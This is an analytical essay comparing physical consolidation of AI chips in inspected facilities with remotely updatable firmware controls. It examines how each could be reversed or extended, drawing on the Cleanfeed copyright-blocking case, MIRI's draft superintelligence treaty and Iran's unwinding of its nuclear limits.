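# Undoing AI chip controls: physical consolidation compared with remotely updatable controls

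## Two ways to control AI chips, and what undoing them means

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running artificial-intelligence models. The best-known example is Nvidia's H100, and analysts often measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, need very large numbers of AI chips, so governments could control AI by controlling the chips. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to do this. Under chip consolidation, governments would gather AI chips in a limited number of declared facilities and send in inspectors. Under on-chip control, they would leave the chips where they are and require a built-in mechanism that reports on, restricts or stops their use. Officials or manufacturers would then adjust that mechanism remotely by updating the chip's firmware, the low-level software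 that runs it.

Both kinds of control would give somebody a great deal of power over other people's computing. If the people in charge abuse that power, how easily can others undo the control? And how easily could the people in charge use it for something nobody agreed to, such as restricting political content or switching off an opponent's chips?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working as one machine, and the number has climbed because more computation has reliably produced better models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the computation used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, which compounds to less than a hundredfold over the same span. Developers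 made up much of the difference by spending more and wiring more chips together. By early 2024, Amazon's cloud business had announced a single machine with 20,000 H100s, which would draw over 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

A machine of that size is hard to hide, and Sastry and colleagues list three other properties that make chips easier to regulate. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Inspectors can count chips and measure their performance. The supply also depends on a handful of firms. In 2024 TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, since anyone can copy them once they are public. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts this argument but doubts that it will hold for long, because algorithms are becoming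 more efficient, developers can spread training over several sites, and the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is ending.

Under chip consolidation, owners would declare their chips and move them into listed buildings, where inspectors would count them and check on their use. One draft treaty would make this an international obligation. A significant share of frontier computing already sits in relatively few large data centres; Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Because the control is physical, whoever has custody of the chips can unplug the network cable or cut the power, and changing the regime generally requires someone to move hardware, let inspectors in or send them home.

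On-chip control works at a distance. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an influential report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlines a design that puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would let the chip run only if its firmware is valid and up to date. Where the rules require it, the chip would also need a current operating licence, which is a signed permission that expires. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives examples of possible uses. A chip could answer timed signals from servers in known places, so an official could calculate its maximum distance from them and confirm that it is not in China. An exporter could cap the number of chips that exchange data at high speed, and change the cap later. Some designs would need several states to sign each change.

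Parts of this are already in use. iPhones contain similar hardware to keep out unauthorised applications, and Google uses it to check that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. The versions that governments would need are much less mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips carry them. CNAS expects that on-chip control would still need records of who owns which chips and, in some settings, physical inspections for tampering.

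Sastry and colleagues see a risk of abuse in both approaches. They warn that remote enforcement could directly invite abuse, and that attackers could exploit a remote disabling mechanism. They also warn that a shared international AI project, which would pool development as well as hardware, could in the worst case help an oppressive government monopolise the technology.

### One update, from the signer's key to the chip

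Suppose an exported chip runs firmware version 7, which lets it exchange data at full speed with up to 1,000 other chips. The exporter then writes version 8, which lowers the limit to 100.

The party with authority over the firmware, the signer, generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret, usually inside a device designed never to release it. Before the chip is sold, the manufacturer writes the public key, or a fingerprint of it, into a part of the chip's memory that nobody can alter afterwards.

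To release version 8, the signer first runs the whole file, version number included, through a hash function. This procedure boils a file of any length down to a short fingerprint, and a change to a single character produces a completely different one. The signer then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce a signature. If *m* is the firmware file:

*h* = Hash(*m*)

*s* = Sign(private key, *h*)

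The file and its signature together make a signed update. The chip checks the update on arrival, so the delivery method hardly matters, and even a stranger could bring it on a memory stick.

A small program fixed in the chip at manufacture recomputes the fingerprint from the received file. It then uses the public key to check whether *s* matches that fingerprint. Only the holder of the private key could have produced a matching *s*. If someone altered the file on the way or signed it with a different key, the check fails and the chip does not load the file.

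The chip also checks the version number. An owner who dislikes the new cap may well have kept a copy of version 7, which would pass the signature check because it is genuine. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling it. The chip keeps a counter that can only go up, often a row of tiny fuses that it burns one at a time, and advances the counter once version 8 is in place. It then refuses anything numbered 7 or lower, even if the signature is valid.

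Attestation lets the exporter check whether the chip is running version 8. The exporter sends the chip a random number. The chip uses its private key to sign that number together with a fingerprint of the firmware it is running, and returns the result. The exporter checks the signature using the manufacturer's record of that chip's public key. Without the random number, an owner could record an old answer and send it again.

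Nothing described so far obliges the owner to install version 8, but the operating licence can. If the licence expires every month, and the exporter renews it only for chips that attest to running version 8, a chip still on version 7 will stop working at the end of the month. CNAS values this because users would have to install security patches. The exporter could force users to install any other update in the same way.

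The signature test establishes who approved an update and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether its contents are wise or lawful. A cap on cluster size and an instruction to stop working for a particular newspaper would both pass with the right signature. Rollback protection stops the owner from going back to version 7, but the signer can still take the contents of version 7, number them 9 and sign them. As long as the chip's defences hold, undoing a restriction therefore requires the cooperation of whoever holds the key that imposed it, or somebody able to compel them.

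### Repeal, removal and restoration

Version 9 would return the cap to 1,000. The exporter could fairly call the restriction reversible and a critic could fairly deny it, because they would be using "reversible" in different senses.

Repeal means withdrawing a rule but keeping the ability to enforce it. Version 9 is a repeal because the chips work as they did before, and version 10 can bring back the cap of 100 the following week.

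Removal takes away the means of enforcement, so nobody can simply reimpose the rule. An owner might replace the chips with others that lack the security module. If the designers had provided for it, the signer might issue a last update that permanently burns out the licence check. With consolidated chips, removal would mean trucking them back to their owners' buildings, and a government would have to collect them again to regain control.

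Restoration gives people back what they lost while the rule was in force. If the cap delayed a research group by half a year, compensation may cover the salaries, but it can't return the time or any lead over a rival that the group may have lost.

A control can do well on one of these and badly on the others. A signed update might repeal a rule within hours, but that would achieve little if the people who abused the rule still held the key. Removing anything built into silicon is slow. Sastry and colleagues note, as an advantage of hardware mechanisms, that they keep working throughout the chip's life, wherever it is and whoever owns it. That same persistence makes them hard to remove.

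### Function creep, and a filter called Cleanfeed

A control can also go wrong when it is extended to purposes other than those for which people accepted it, which is usually called function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications used the term every year but none had analysed it. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". Each step seems like a small extension of what the system already does, but together the steps turn it into a different kind of system, and people who would have objected to that system never have an obvious moment to do so. Koops considers function creep close to ratchet effects, which are changes that are easy to make in one direction and hard to reverse.

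An openly decided extension is different from creep, even if the new use is the same. When a parliament debates and votes on a second use for a police database, opponents know whom to blame. The database's use creeps if officials instead start running other searches because the database happens to allow them.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, quotes Koops's definition and objects to treating function creep as an exception. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing. This seems the safer assumption for firmware. CNAS itself points out that once governments have mandated the security features in AI chips, they need not use them immediately and can respond quickly to new threats later. CNAS means this as a recommendation, but it also describes a system whose purposes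 are partly undecided when people accept it.

Britain offers an example involving a much simpler technology. In 2004 the internet provider BT voluntarily introduced Cleanfeed, a filter against images of child abuse. Richard Clayton, who had studied the system for his doctorate, described how it works on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper. The first stage diverts web traffic for certain internet addresses to an intermediate machine, and in the second stage that machine blocks particular pages. The filter works from a list of addresses, regardless of what the pages contain, so it can be used to block any page whose address is added to the list.

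BT knew about the risk. In *Newzbin2*, the Irish law blogger T.J. McIntyre (2011) recalls a 2004 briefing where a BT director said the company "would simply cancel the project" if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great. The director also thought copyright holders were unlikely to target BT.

Six Hollywood studios proved him wrong. They had already won a case against the company behind Newzbin, a site that helped members find and download pirated films. The site shut down, but an almost identical one, Newzbin2, appeared at the same address, run by unknown operators who seemed to be beyond the reach of the English courts. The studios therefore applied for an injunction under section 97A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 to make BT block its customers' access to the site. The draft order, which SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reproduces, named Cleanfeed,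 the filter BT already had, and BT would comply if it used it.

Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios in the High Court on 28 July 2011. *NewzBin2* (Meale 2011) describes the ruling as the first section 97A injunction against an internet provider. McIntyre quotes the judge calling the order clear and precise, since it merely required BT to use "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose". BT accepted that this was feasible and did not suggest that the cost was excessive. McIntyre thinks the existing filter kept BT from arguing that a duty to block had no clear legal basis or that BT could not tell what the duty involved. Clayton quotes the judge's view that the order would be justified even if it kept only a minority of users away from the site.

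McIntyre calls this function creep, and he is half right on Koops's definition, which requires the change to be imperceptible. The court ruled openly, after a contested hearing, in a published judgment of 204 paragraphs. But the most important step came in 2004, seven years before anyone argued in court about copyright, when BT built a system that could block anything on a list and presented it as a measure against child abuse images.

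BT might have lost even without its Cleanfeed filter, because the studios regarded the application as a test case and intended to seek similar orders against every other significant provider in the country. But without the filter, the studios might not have targeted BT first. According to a film-industry representative whom McIntyre quotes, they chose BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology in place.

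### Six questions for any control

An inspected building and a signed update have little in common, so a comparison has to be based on how people can change them. Six questions cover most of that comparison. We can try them first on Cleanfeed, because SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) prints the terms of the final order, which the judge settled on 26 October 2011.

1. Who can tighten it? The studios could, within limits. BT had to block further addresses that they notified in writing, as long as those addresses served mainly to reach Newzbin2. For a different site they needed a different order.

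2. Who can loosen it? BT could not do so alone. The order let it suspend Cleanfeed temporarily if the studios consented in writing, and either side could return to court if circumstances changed. In 2004 BT had counted on being able to cancel the project. Now even a pause without its opponents' permission risked a breach.

3. How fast? The terms took three months to settle after the judgment, and BT then had 14 days to start blocking. The next provider took less time. On 12 December 2011 another judge made a similar order against Sky, which did not oppose it, as Arnold recounts in a later judgment, *Dramatico Entertainment Ltd and Others v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd and Others*.

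4. At what cost, and to whom? The blocking itself was cheap enough that BT did not argue the point. Resisting was dearer, because BT had to pay the studios' legal costs from 17 December 2010 until the judgment.

5. How visibly? Anybody could read the order. The additional addresses went from the studios to BT by written notice, a much less public channel.

6. What remains afterwards? Had the studios dropped their case against Newzbin2, BT would still have had Cleanfeed, and copyright holders would still have had the precedent. In *Dramatico* they used it to ask for a block on another site, The Pirate Bay, with Sky and BT both among the defendants.

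## A draft treaty that gathers chips in declared facilities

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, published a draft treaty centred on chip consolidation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. They define this as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet and that many of their numbers are guesses. But they have written out all fifteen articles, including who could tighten or loosen the controls and how a country could leave.

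Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would decide by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, it may never have any others. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical rules. The Council would appoint that body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term.

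The coalition would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need permission. The ban would have applied to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models. The rules about chips are meant to make these limits enforceable, since inspectors can't tell what anyone is training if they don't know where the chips are.

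### Sixteen chips and above

Article V covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s if the chips are in the same place, work on the same task or exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second. Three standard servers in one building, with eight H100s each, would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that much computing capacity. MIRI compares it to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab.

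The authors chose 16 to fit the training limits. An H100 can in theory perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a number format that gives up precision for speed. Scher and colleagues assume that it manages half of that in practice:

16 chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² FLOP ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

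10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore evade the permission requirement in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned range. Someone with 100,000 H100s could reach the banned range in less than three hours.

Each state would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every covered cluster on its territory, bring it into declared facilities, and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would need access to the facilities, perhaps within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Before an owner could move chips, even within the country, the state would have to give 14 days' notice and the technical body would have to approve. Broken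 chips would count as working ones until inspectors had supervised and certified their destruction, and nobody could resell the parts without permission.

The 120 days look optimistic even by the paper's own schedule. In Appendix D, which explains how states would locate and consolidate their chips, authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The search for clusters between 16 and 100 continues into the second year.

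### What would have to move

For most of the chips, the apparent cost of building and dismantling a regime of this kind would not on its own make it hard to undo.

Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, as long as inspectors could monitor them. Appendix D applies this to sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless they prove impossible to secure. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into bigger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Appendix D has no separate rule for the sizes in between. Since a few large facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, most chips would not have to move.

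Undoing the control of a chip that never moved mainly means withdrawing the inspectors and removing their cameras. Some technical restrictions would also be easy to reverse. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow network cables, which would leave a cluster able to answer users' questions but nearly useless for large-scale training. Once the inspectors had left, the owner could install faster cables without a cryptographic signature from anyone.

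The register would be harder to get rid of, because a government that ended inspection would still know who owned which chips, and where they were, at the last 90-day update. That would help it reimpose the controls, although the list would go out of date as owners bought and sold hardware.

To illustrate the scale for chips that do have to move, suppose that 500 owners have 200 H100s each, 100,000 in total, and that all the chips need newly built space. An H100 draws 700 watts by itself, but the servers and network equipment around it need power too. Amazon's 20,000-chip machine works out at 1,250 watts or more per chip before cooling. Assume also that a data centre, including its power supply and cooling, costs $10 million to build per megawatt of computing equipment, which is a round number for the example and not a market price.

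100,000 chips × 1,250 watts = 125 megawatts

125 megawatts × $10 million per megawatt = $1.25 billion

At $500,000 for every 16, the chips would cost about $3.1 billion, so rehousing them would add around 40 per cent, or 80 per cent if construction cost twice as much. Transport, security and lost working time would add further costs. A company with all 100,000 chips already in one data centre would need none of this construction.

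Reversing the consolidation would probably cost much less. Some owners would leave their chips in the new building and pay rent. Others would still have a room with enough power and cooling, and would pay only for transport and installation. Owners who had given up their old space would need to build or rent again, but not immediately. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so an owner could keep the old chips where they were until they were retired and install the next generation in its own facility.

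This assumes that the owners still own their chips. Appendix D also lets governments buy chips outright, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could take them by eminent domain, its power to seize private property for public purposes in return for compensation. If a government acquired chips in these ways on a large scale, it would keep them when inspections ended, because the former owners would already have been paid for them.

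### Changing the rules while the chips stay put

The buildings, then, would be a weak obstacle to undoing the regime. They would be an even weaker obstacle to extending it, because the people in charge could change what the inspectors enforce without touching the hardware. Several of them could do so without amending the agreement:

| What could change | Who could change it | What could stop them |
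|---|---|---|
| FLOP limits, the 16-chip line or the boundaries of restricted research, in urgent cases | The Director-General | The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it |
| The whitelist of techniques for training runs above 10²² FLOP | The technical body | A veto by either Council member |
| How many facilities a state may spread its chips across | The technical body | A veto by either Council member |
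| The speed of chips and of the connections between them | The technical body | A veto by either Council member |
| Permission for a particular training run above 10²² FLOP | The American or Chinese inspector on site | No stated limit on the grounds for refusal |
| The number of AI chips that factories may produce each year | The Council | Either member's refusal |

The emergency power could do lasting damage despite its 30-day limit. For example, a university lab with 12 H100s does not have to declare them. If the Director-General decides that waiting would be a security risk and lowers the threshold from 16 to 8, a figure Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, the lab will have a covered cluster in an undeclared room. Article V forbids splitting up a cluster to get below the threshold, and the 120-day grace period ran only from the agreement's entry into force, so the government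 moves the chips to a declared facility. If the Council fails to agree on the change a month later, the threshold returns to 16, but the lab can't get its chips back without another 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

The articles leave open whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again, and whether a Council member could veto an emergency change during the first 30 days. A negotiator worried about abuse would want both points settled.

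The whitelist of techniques could become more restrictive even if nobody changes it. Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only methods on the list, so a new method is forbidden until the technical body adds it and neither Council member objects. As researchers invent better methods, the list would exclude a growing share of what developers know how to do. This is intentional, since the coalition wants to stop AI from becoming more capable. But a government on the Council could also keep a harmless method from other countries' developers by vetoing its addition.

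The treaty's inspectors could use their powers for political censorship. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer must submit all the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must each approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand modifications. Their stated task is to check that the code uses only whitelisted techniques, but Article IV doesn't limit their objections to that. A Chinese inspector could object to a dataset full of newspapers that Beijing censors, and an American inspector could hold up a company that had fallen out with the White House. The developer's government could complain to the Council, but the Council couldn't act unless the inspector's own government agreed.

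The check would not cover smaller training runs or existing models, which limits the damage. A government could not use it to change what people ask an old chatbot, but it could still influence the models that replace old ones, without a vote, a published rule or new equipment.

### A veto works in both directions

The veto is the obvious safeguard against all this. China could stop the United States from turning the technical body against Chinese companies, and vice versa. But either country could also veto a loosening of the limits. Under Article III, the Council adopts a proposed change only by consensus, and amendments under Article XIV need consensus too. Scher and colleagues present this as a strength, because the agreement would be "resilient to short-term pressures" to relax its limits.

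Suppose the technical body concludes, ten years into the treaty, that runs up to 10²⁵ FLOP are safe. The United States agrees, but China suspects that American companies would benefit more and vetoes the change, so the limit stays at 10²⁴. The United States could just as easily have vetoed a proposal to tighten the limit to 10²³. The veto can block loosening and tightening alike, but either way the existing ban stays in place.

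The Director-General may loosen the rules somewhat without an amendment by exempting activities he or she considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, unless a Council member vetoes the exemption. The emergency power is available only where inaction would be a security risk, which is easier to argue when making rules stricter than when relaxing them. If a Director-General used this power too freely, the Council could recall him or her, but presumably only by consensus, so one member could block a removal that the other wanted.

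States outside the two-member Council would have no veto. They could recommend amendments, which the Council would not have to adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council therefore protects the United States and China from each other but gives other states much less protection. If the United States and China agreed to lower a limit, a company in Brazil or Germany would have to comply, and its own government could not block the change.

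### Leaving the agreement

The agreement would have no end date. Article XV would let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording that Scher and colleagues take from older arms-control treaties. The state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the departing state would have to send all its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a controlled site that the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. Scher and colleagues say that these measures go beyond what they readily found in the history of withdrawal clauses. Even after leaving, the state could still face sanctions or, as a last resort, military strikes if there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

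Leaving lawfully would therefore cost far more than moving chips between buildings. In the example above, the country would lose all $3.1 billion worth of chips that it had just paid $1.25 billion to rehouse, along with the contents of its large data centres. Under the same clause, a national parliament that came to regret the regime could not repeal the domestic consolidation law without either breaking the agreement or giving notice and surrendering the hardware.

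Breaking the agreement would be much quicker. The large data centres would still be in the country and staffed by their owners, and the government could refuse to admit inspectors. The coalition could respond with sanctions or force, which a small country would have to take seriously but the United States or China might not. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem and point out that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions, and the limits on Iran's nuclear programme raised a similar question about what a state can do with the equipment it keeps.

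The paper mentions three ways to make withdrawal harder. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently shut the clusters down. New chips could require operating licences from several states, or countries could keep important hardware on third-party territory. The first two are forms of on-chip control. The draft treaty makes none of the three a condition of membership, because it was designed to stick to minimal deterrence. Inspecting facilities does not by itself stop a powerful government from leaving the treaty with its computing capacity intact.

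The restrictions could also end because they had done their job. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting them:

- alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have successfully solved problems for years;
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
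- a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The authors expect that all this could take decades.

These conditions appear in the explanatory part of the report, not in the articles. Even if researchers met all of them, no restriction would lapse automatically. The two Council members would still have to agree that the conditions had been met, and each would have reasons unrelated to safety to disagree. A country might prefer to keep the ban just because it was behind in AI.

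Some researchers who would rather slow AI development than halt it complain that the draft has no exit plan. They worry that the research ban would delay the alignment work an exit depends on, since many experiments need capable models and a lot of computing power. They also expect the regime to collapse before anyone can end it in an orderly way, as similar regimes often did in their war games. Defenders answer that a standing international body could judge the evidence when it arrived, and that nobody can sensibly specify today what a convincing safety case will look like in twenty years.

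The defenders are right that a detailed timetable would be guesswork, but the draft could still change what happens when the Council does nothing. For example, its restrictions could expire every five years unless both members renewed them, so a veto would end the restrictions instead of prolonging them. Scher and colleagues would presumably reject this because a single impatient government could then restart the race. That objection is serious if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe. It also means that they have deliberately made the regime hard to repeal, and that reversing it depends on the good faith of two governments.

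### The charge of authoritarianism

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025), a blog post about an earlier paper by three of the same authors, calls their ideas an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". Those ideas included chip tracking, centralised data centres and off-switches in hardware. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers.

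They reply mainly that the alternative is worse. If the race continues, they expect a private company, perhaps with government partners, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. Between one and ten people might then control the most powerful technology in history, and nobody could remove them. An agreement that prevents superintelligence would allow time to develop better institutions. They add that many of the necessary powers have precedents, since the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where governments did gain new powers, multilateral controls, transparency and narrowly defined authority could reduce the risk.

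The strength of this argument depends heavily on whether the reader expects superintelligence soon. A reader who does may accept a good deal of risk from inspectors. To a reader who thinks it is many decades away, the ten people with unlimited power are hypothetical, while the officials with a register of every large computing cluster would start work within months. Even if the authors are right about the race, they have compared their agreement only with having no agreement, so they have not shown that it is the least open to abuse of the agreements that would stop the race.

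The safeguards they mention are only partly present in the articles. The veto is a real multilateral control. But only states can start the dispute procedure, so a researcher or company would have to persuade a government to take up the case. Article X offers whistleblowers generous protection, including asylum, but it covers only people who report violations of the agreement or activities that could lead to human extinction. An employee who revealed that an inspector had blocked a model for political reasons might not qualify, because Article IV does not clearly forbid such blocking. Transparency is also limited, because the technical body would publish details of its model tests only if the Director-General thought publication might reduce the chance of extinction.

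Some of the precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for restricting research aren't reassuring either. For example, until 1996 the US government classified encryption as a defence article under its arms-export rules, and used those rules to hold back private companies' development and use of it. The paper also mentions hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. These cases show that governments can restrict research, but also that officials have used powers over weapons against a technology that ordinary people now rely on for banking and private messages.

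Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) takes a more relaxed view. It defends a different proposal, Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly supervise a slower build-up of AI instead of halting it. The blogger compares Plan A's chip rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and submit to inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but has not created a police state. The blogger argues that chips should be even easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

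The Xanax comparison is a good answer to people who imagine inspectors searching their laptops. MIRI's draft would also leave most individuals alone because of its 16-chip threshold, although its tracking of researchers would go well beyond anything in the comparison. The analogy is less helpful for thinking about misuse by those in charge, because drug inspectors do not decide which political texts a factory may use, and two rival governments do not jointly run every other country's drug controls.

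Astral Codex Ten also concedes that a less idealistic government might enact the parts of Plan A that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it. The order of events in MIRI's draft would make a similar selection easy. Appendix D has national authorities tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement enters into force, when there is not yet a Council, foreign inspector or veto. If negotiations then failed, a government would be left with a national chip-tracking system and none of the international checks that Scher and colleagues offer as a safeguard.

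MIRI announced the draft in *New Report* in November 2025 and promised follow-up posts on several objections, including the threat of authoritarianism. The team soon wrote about countries that might cheat or refuse to join, and about the choice of FLOP limits. As of September 2026, no title on MIRI's list of posts mentioned authoritarianism.

### Why the inspectors come before the firmware

Scher and colleagues write that consolidating chips may be unnecessary once other ways of monitoring them exist, but that for now the only feasible alternative they see is destroying the chips. Their draft treaty would not need to consolidate chips if they could trust remote controls.

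The draft treaty gathers chips in declared facilities for three reasons. Today's chips probably have security weaknesses that an owner could use to get around remote monitoring. Owners can also decline to install new firmware, so a tracking update would miss those with something to hide. Even a good mechanism would be of limited use if nobody knew where the chips were, because owners could work undisturbed until they found a way past it.

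The authors take their estimate of the time needed to fix this from CNAS, which estimated two to five years of development if capable states might secretly try to break the mechanism but would face major consequences if caught. More than a year after CNAS published that estimate, the authors knew of no significant progress and did not shorten it. If authorities were already tracking existing chips, retrofitting them could then take one or two years, instead of the four that new chips might need.

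Firmware would still have a supporting role from the first day. Chips would have to accept location tracking to receive performance or security patches, though owners could avoid the tracking by going without the patches. Scher and colleagues expect this to work on individuals and small groups, but not on a determined state.

They also want the coalition to develop ways to disable chips remotely. The November 2025 draft of *Article VII* lists on-chip mechanisms, including "remote deactivation capabilities", among the possible methods of verification. An earlier version, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, listed on-chip mechanisms but did not mention remote deactivation. The Council could use these capabilities to disable chips if it could not verify compliance, but the two members would have to agree first. The technical body could choose this method of verification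 without an amendment, subject to the usual veto.

Consolidation would make such a mechanism much easier to install. The coalition would already have a register of the chips and access to the buildings, and owners would find it much harder to ignore a firmware update with inspectors present. Article VII would also give owners a reason to accept the retrofit, since chips whose use inspectors could not verify would have to stay switched off. Once the mechanism was installed, removing the inspectors would no longer be enough to undo the regime, because the Council could still disable the chips remotely.

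## Iran's nuclear limits: physical restrictions imposed and undone

Nobody has yet gathered a country's AI chips under international inspection, so nobody knows how quickly a government could reverse the process. Iran's nuclear programme offers a comparison. In 2015 Iran agreed to store most of its uranium-enrichment machines and disable part of a reactor, with international inspectors watching. It later undid much of this, and the inspectors' reports give dates and quantities for most of the steps.

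Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed, raise that share. Engineers connect them in groups called cascades. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent U-235, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so an agreement has to limit their number and use, and a chip agreement would have to limit chips in much the same way.

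Iran accepted such limits in exchange for sanctions relief in a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany on 14 July 2015. Several of the limits had an end date, unlike those in MIRI's draft treaty on AI. According to the text in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal*, Iran could keep at most 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site, for ten years, and some limits on research would last eight years.

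### What Iran had done by January 2016

On 16 January 2016, six months after the deal, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps. Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of its total, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. The IAEA's report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), lists what remained. Natanz had 5,060 machines of the oldest model, the IR-1, and was the only place where Iran could still enrich uranium. Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain, kept 1,044 IR-1s but no nuclear material.

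Iran stored its surplus centrifuges in Hall B of the Natanz plant, under continuous IAEA monitoring, rather than scrapping them. Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* says that about 2,000 of them came from Fordow. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* notes that the dismantled centrifuges were under IAEA seal. A seal lets inspectors see that someone has opened a store, but doesn't prevent it.

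Workers took more drastic steps with some equipment. At the pilot plant in Natanz, where Iran tested new centrifuge models, they disabled one cascade by removing the rotors and electrical systems and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. At Arak, Iran was building a reactor that could have produced plutonium, the other main material for bombs. Workers removed the reactor's core vessel and filled the vessel's openings with concrete, and the IAEA checked that the vessel could not be used in a reactor again.

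In Christian Today's *Iran says it has removed core from Arak reactor*, an Iranian spokesman says the original plan was to cut up the vessel, but Iran refused because it wanted to keep it as "the symbol of Iran's nuclear industry".

### The order in which the limits fell

President Trump took the United States out of the agreement on 8 May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran did nothing drastic for a year, but on 8 May 2019 President Rouhani announced that it no longer felt bound by the cap on its uranium stockpile. According to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, he also threatened to exceed the enrichment limit in 60 days unless the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief.

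Iran broke the stockpile cap first. It could do this without installing anything, by continuing to produce and keeping the product. The cap was 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, equivalent to 202.8 kg of uranium. On 1 July, 54 days after Rouhani's speech, the IAEA (2019) verified a stockpile of 205.0 kg of uranium.

The limit on enrichment lasted another week. On 7 July Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium at Natanz to as much as 5 per cent, instead of the permitted 3.67. The agency's monitors confirmed the breach the next day, according to *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019).

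At this point Iran could still have returned to the agreement easily. The Iran Primer judged that Iran's breaches through August were reversible and made little difference to how soon it could produce enough material for a weapon.

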